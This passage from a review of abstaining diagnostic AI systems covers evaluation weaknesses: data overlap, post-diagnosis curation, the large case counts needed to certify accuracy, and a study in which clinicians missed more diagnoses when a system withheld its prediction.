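The records can make a system look better than it would be in use. The TN5000 files do not identify patients, so Sadib and colleagues could not rule out that images of the same person appeared in both training and test data. In the rare-disease collection, curators recorded the findings after the diagnosis, when doctors knew more about the patient than they would have at first. The patient records and the disease profiles can also draw on the same published reports. Jiang and colleagues' tool was right on 25.6% of ultra-rare cases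 after they removed the most direct overlap, but on only 5.2% under a stricter control.

Strict operating points also need more cases than these collections contain. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would take about 26,600 ultra-rare cases, while their whole source collection has 4,780.

The largest gap is that a risk-coverage curve does not measure what happens to rejected cases. Sadib and colleagues had no radiologists' assessments for the images their system would have referred. Doctors may also react to the abstention itself. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a system withheld its prediction than when they had no system. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to clinicians taking the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease.
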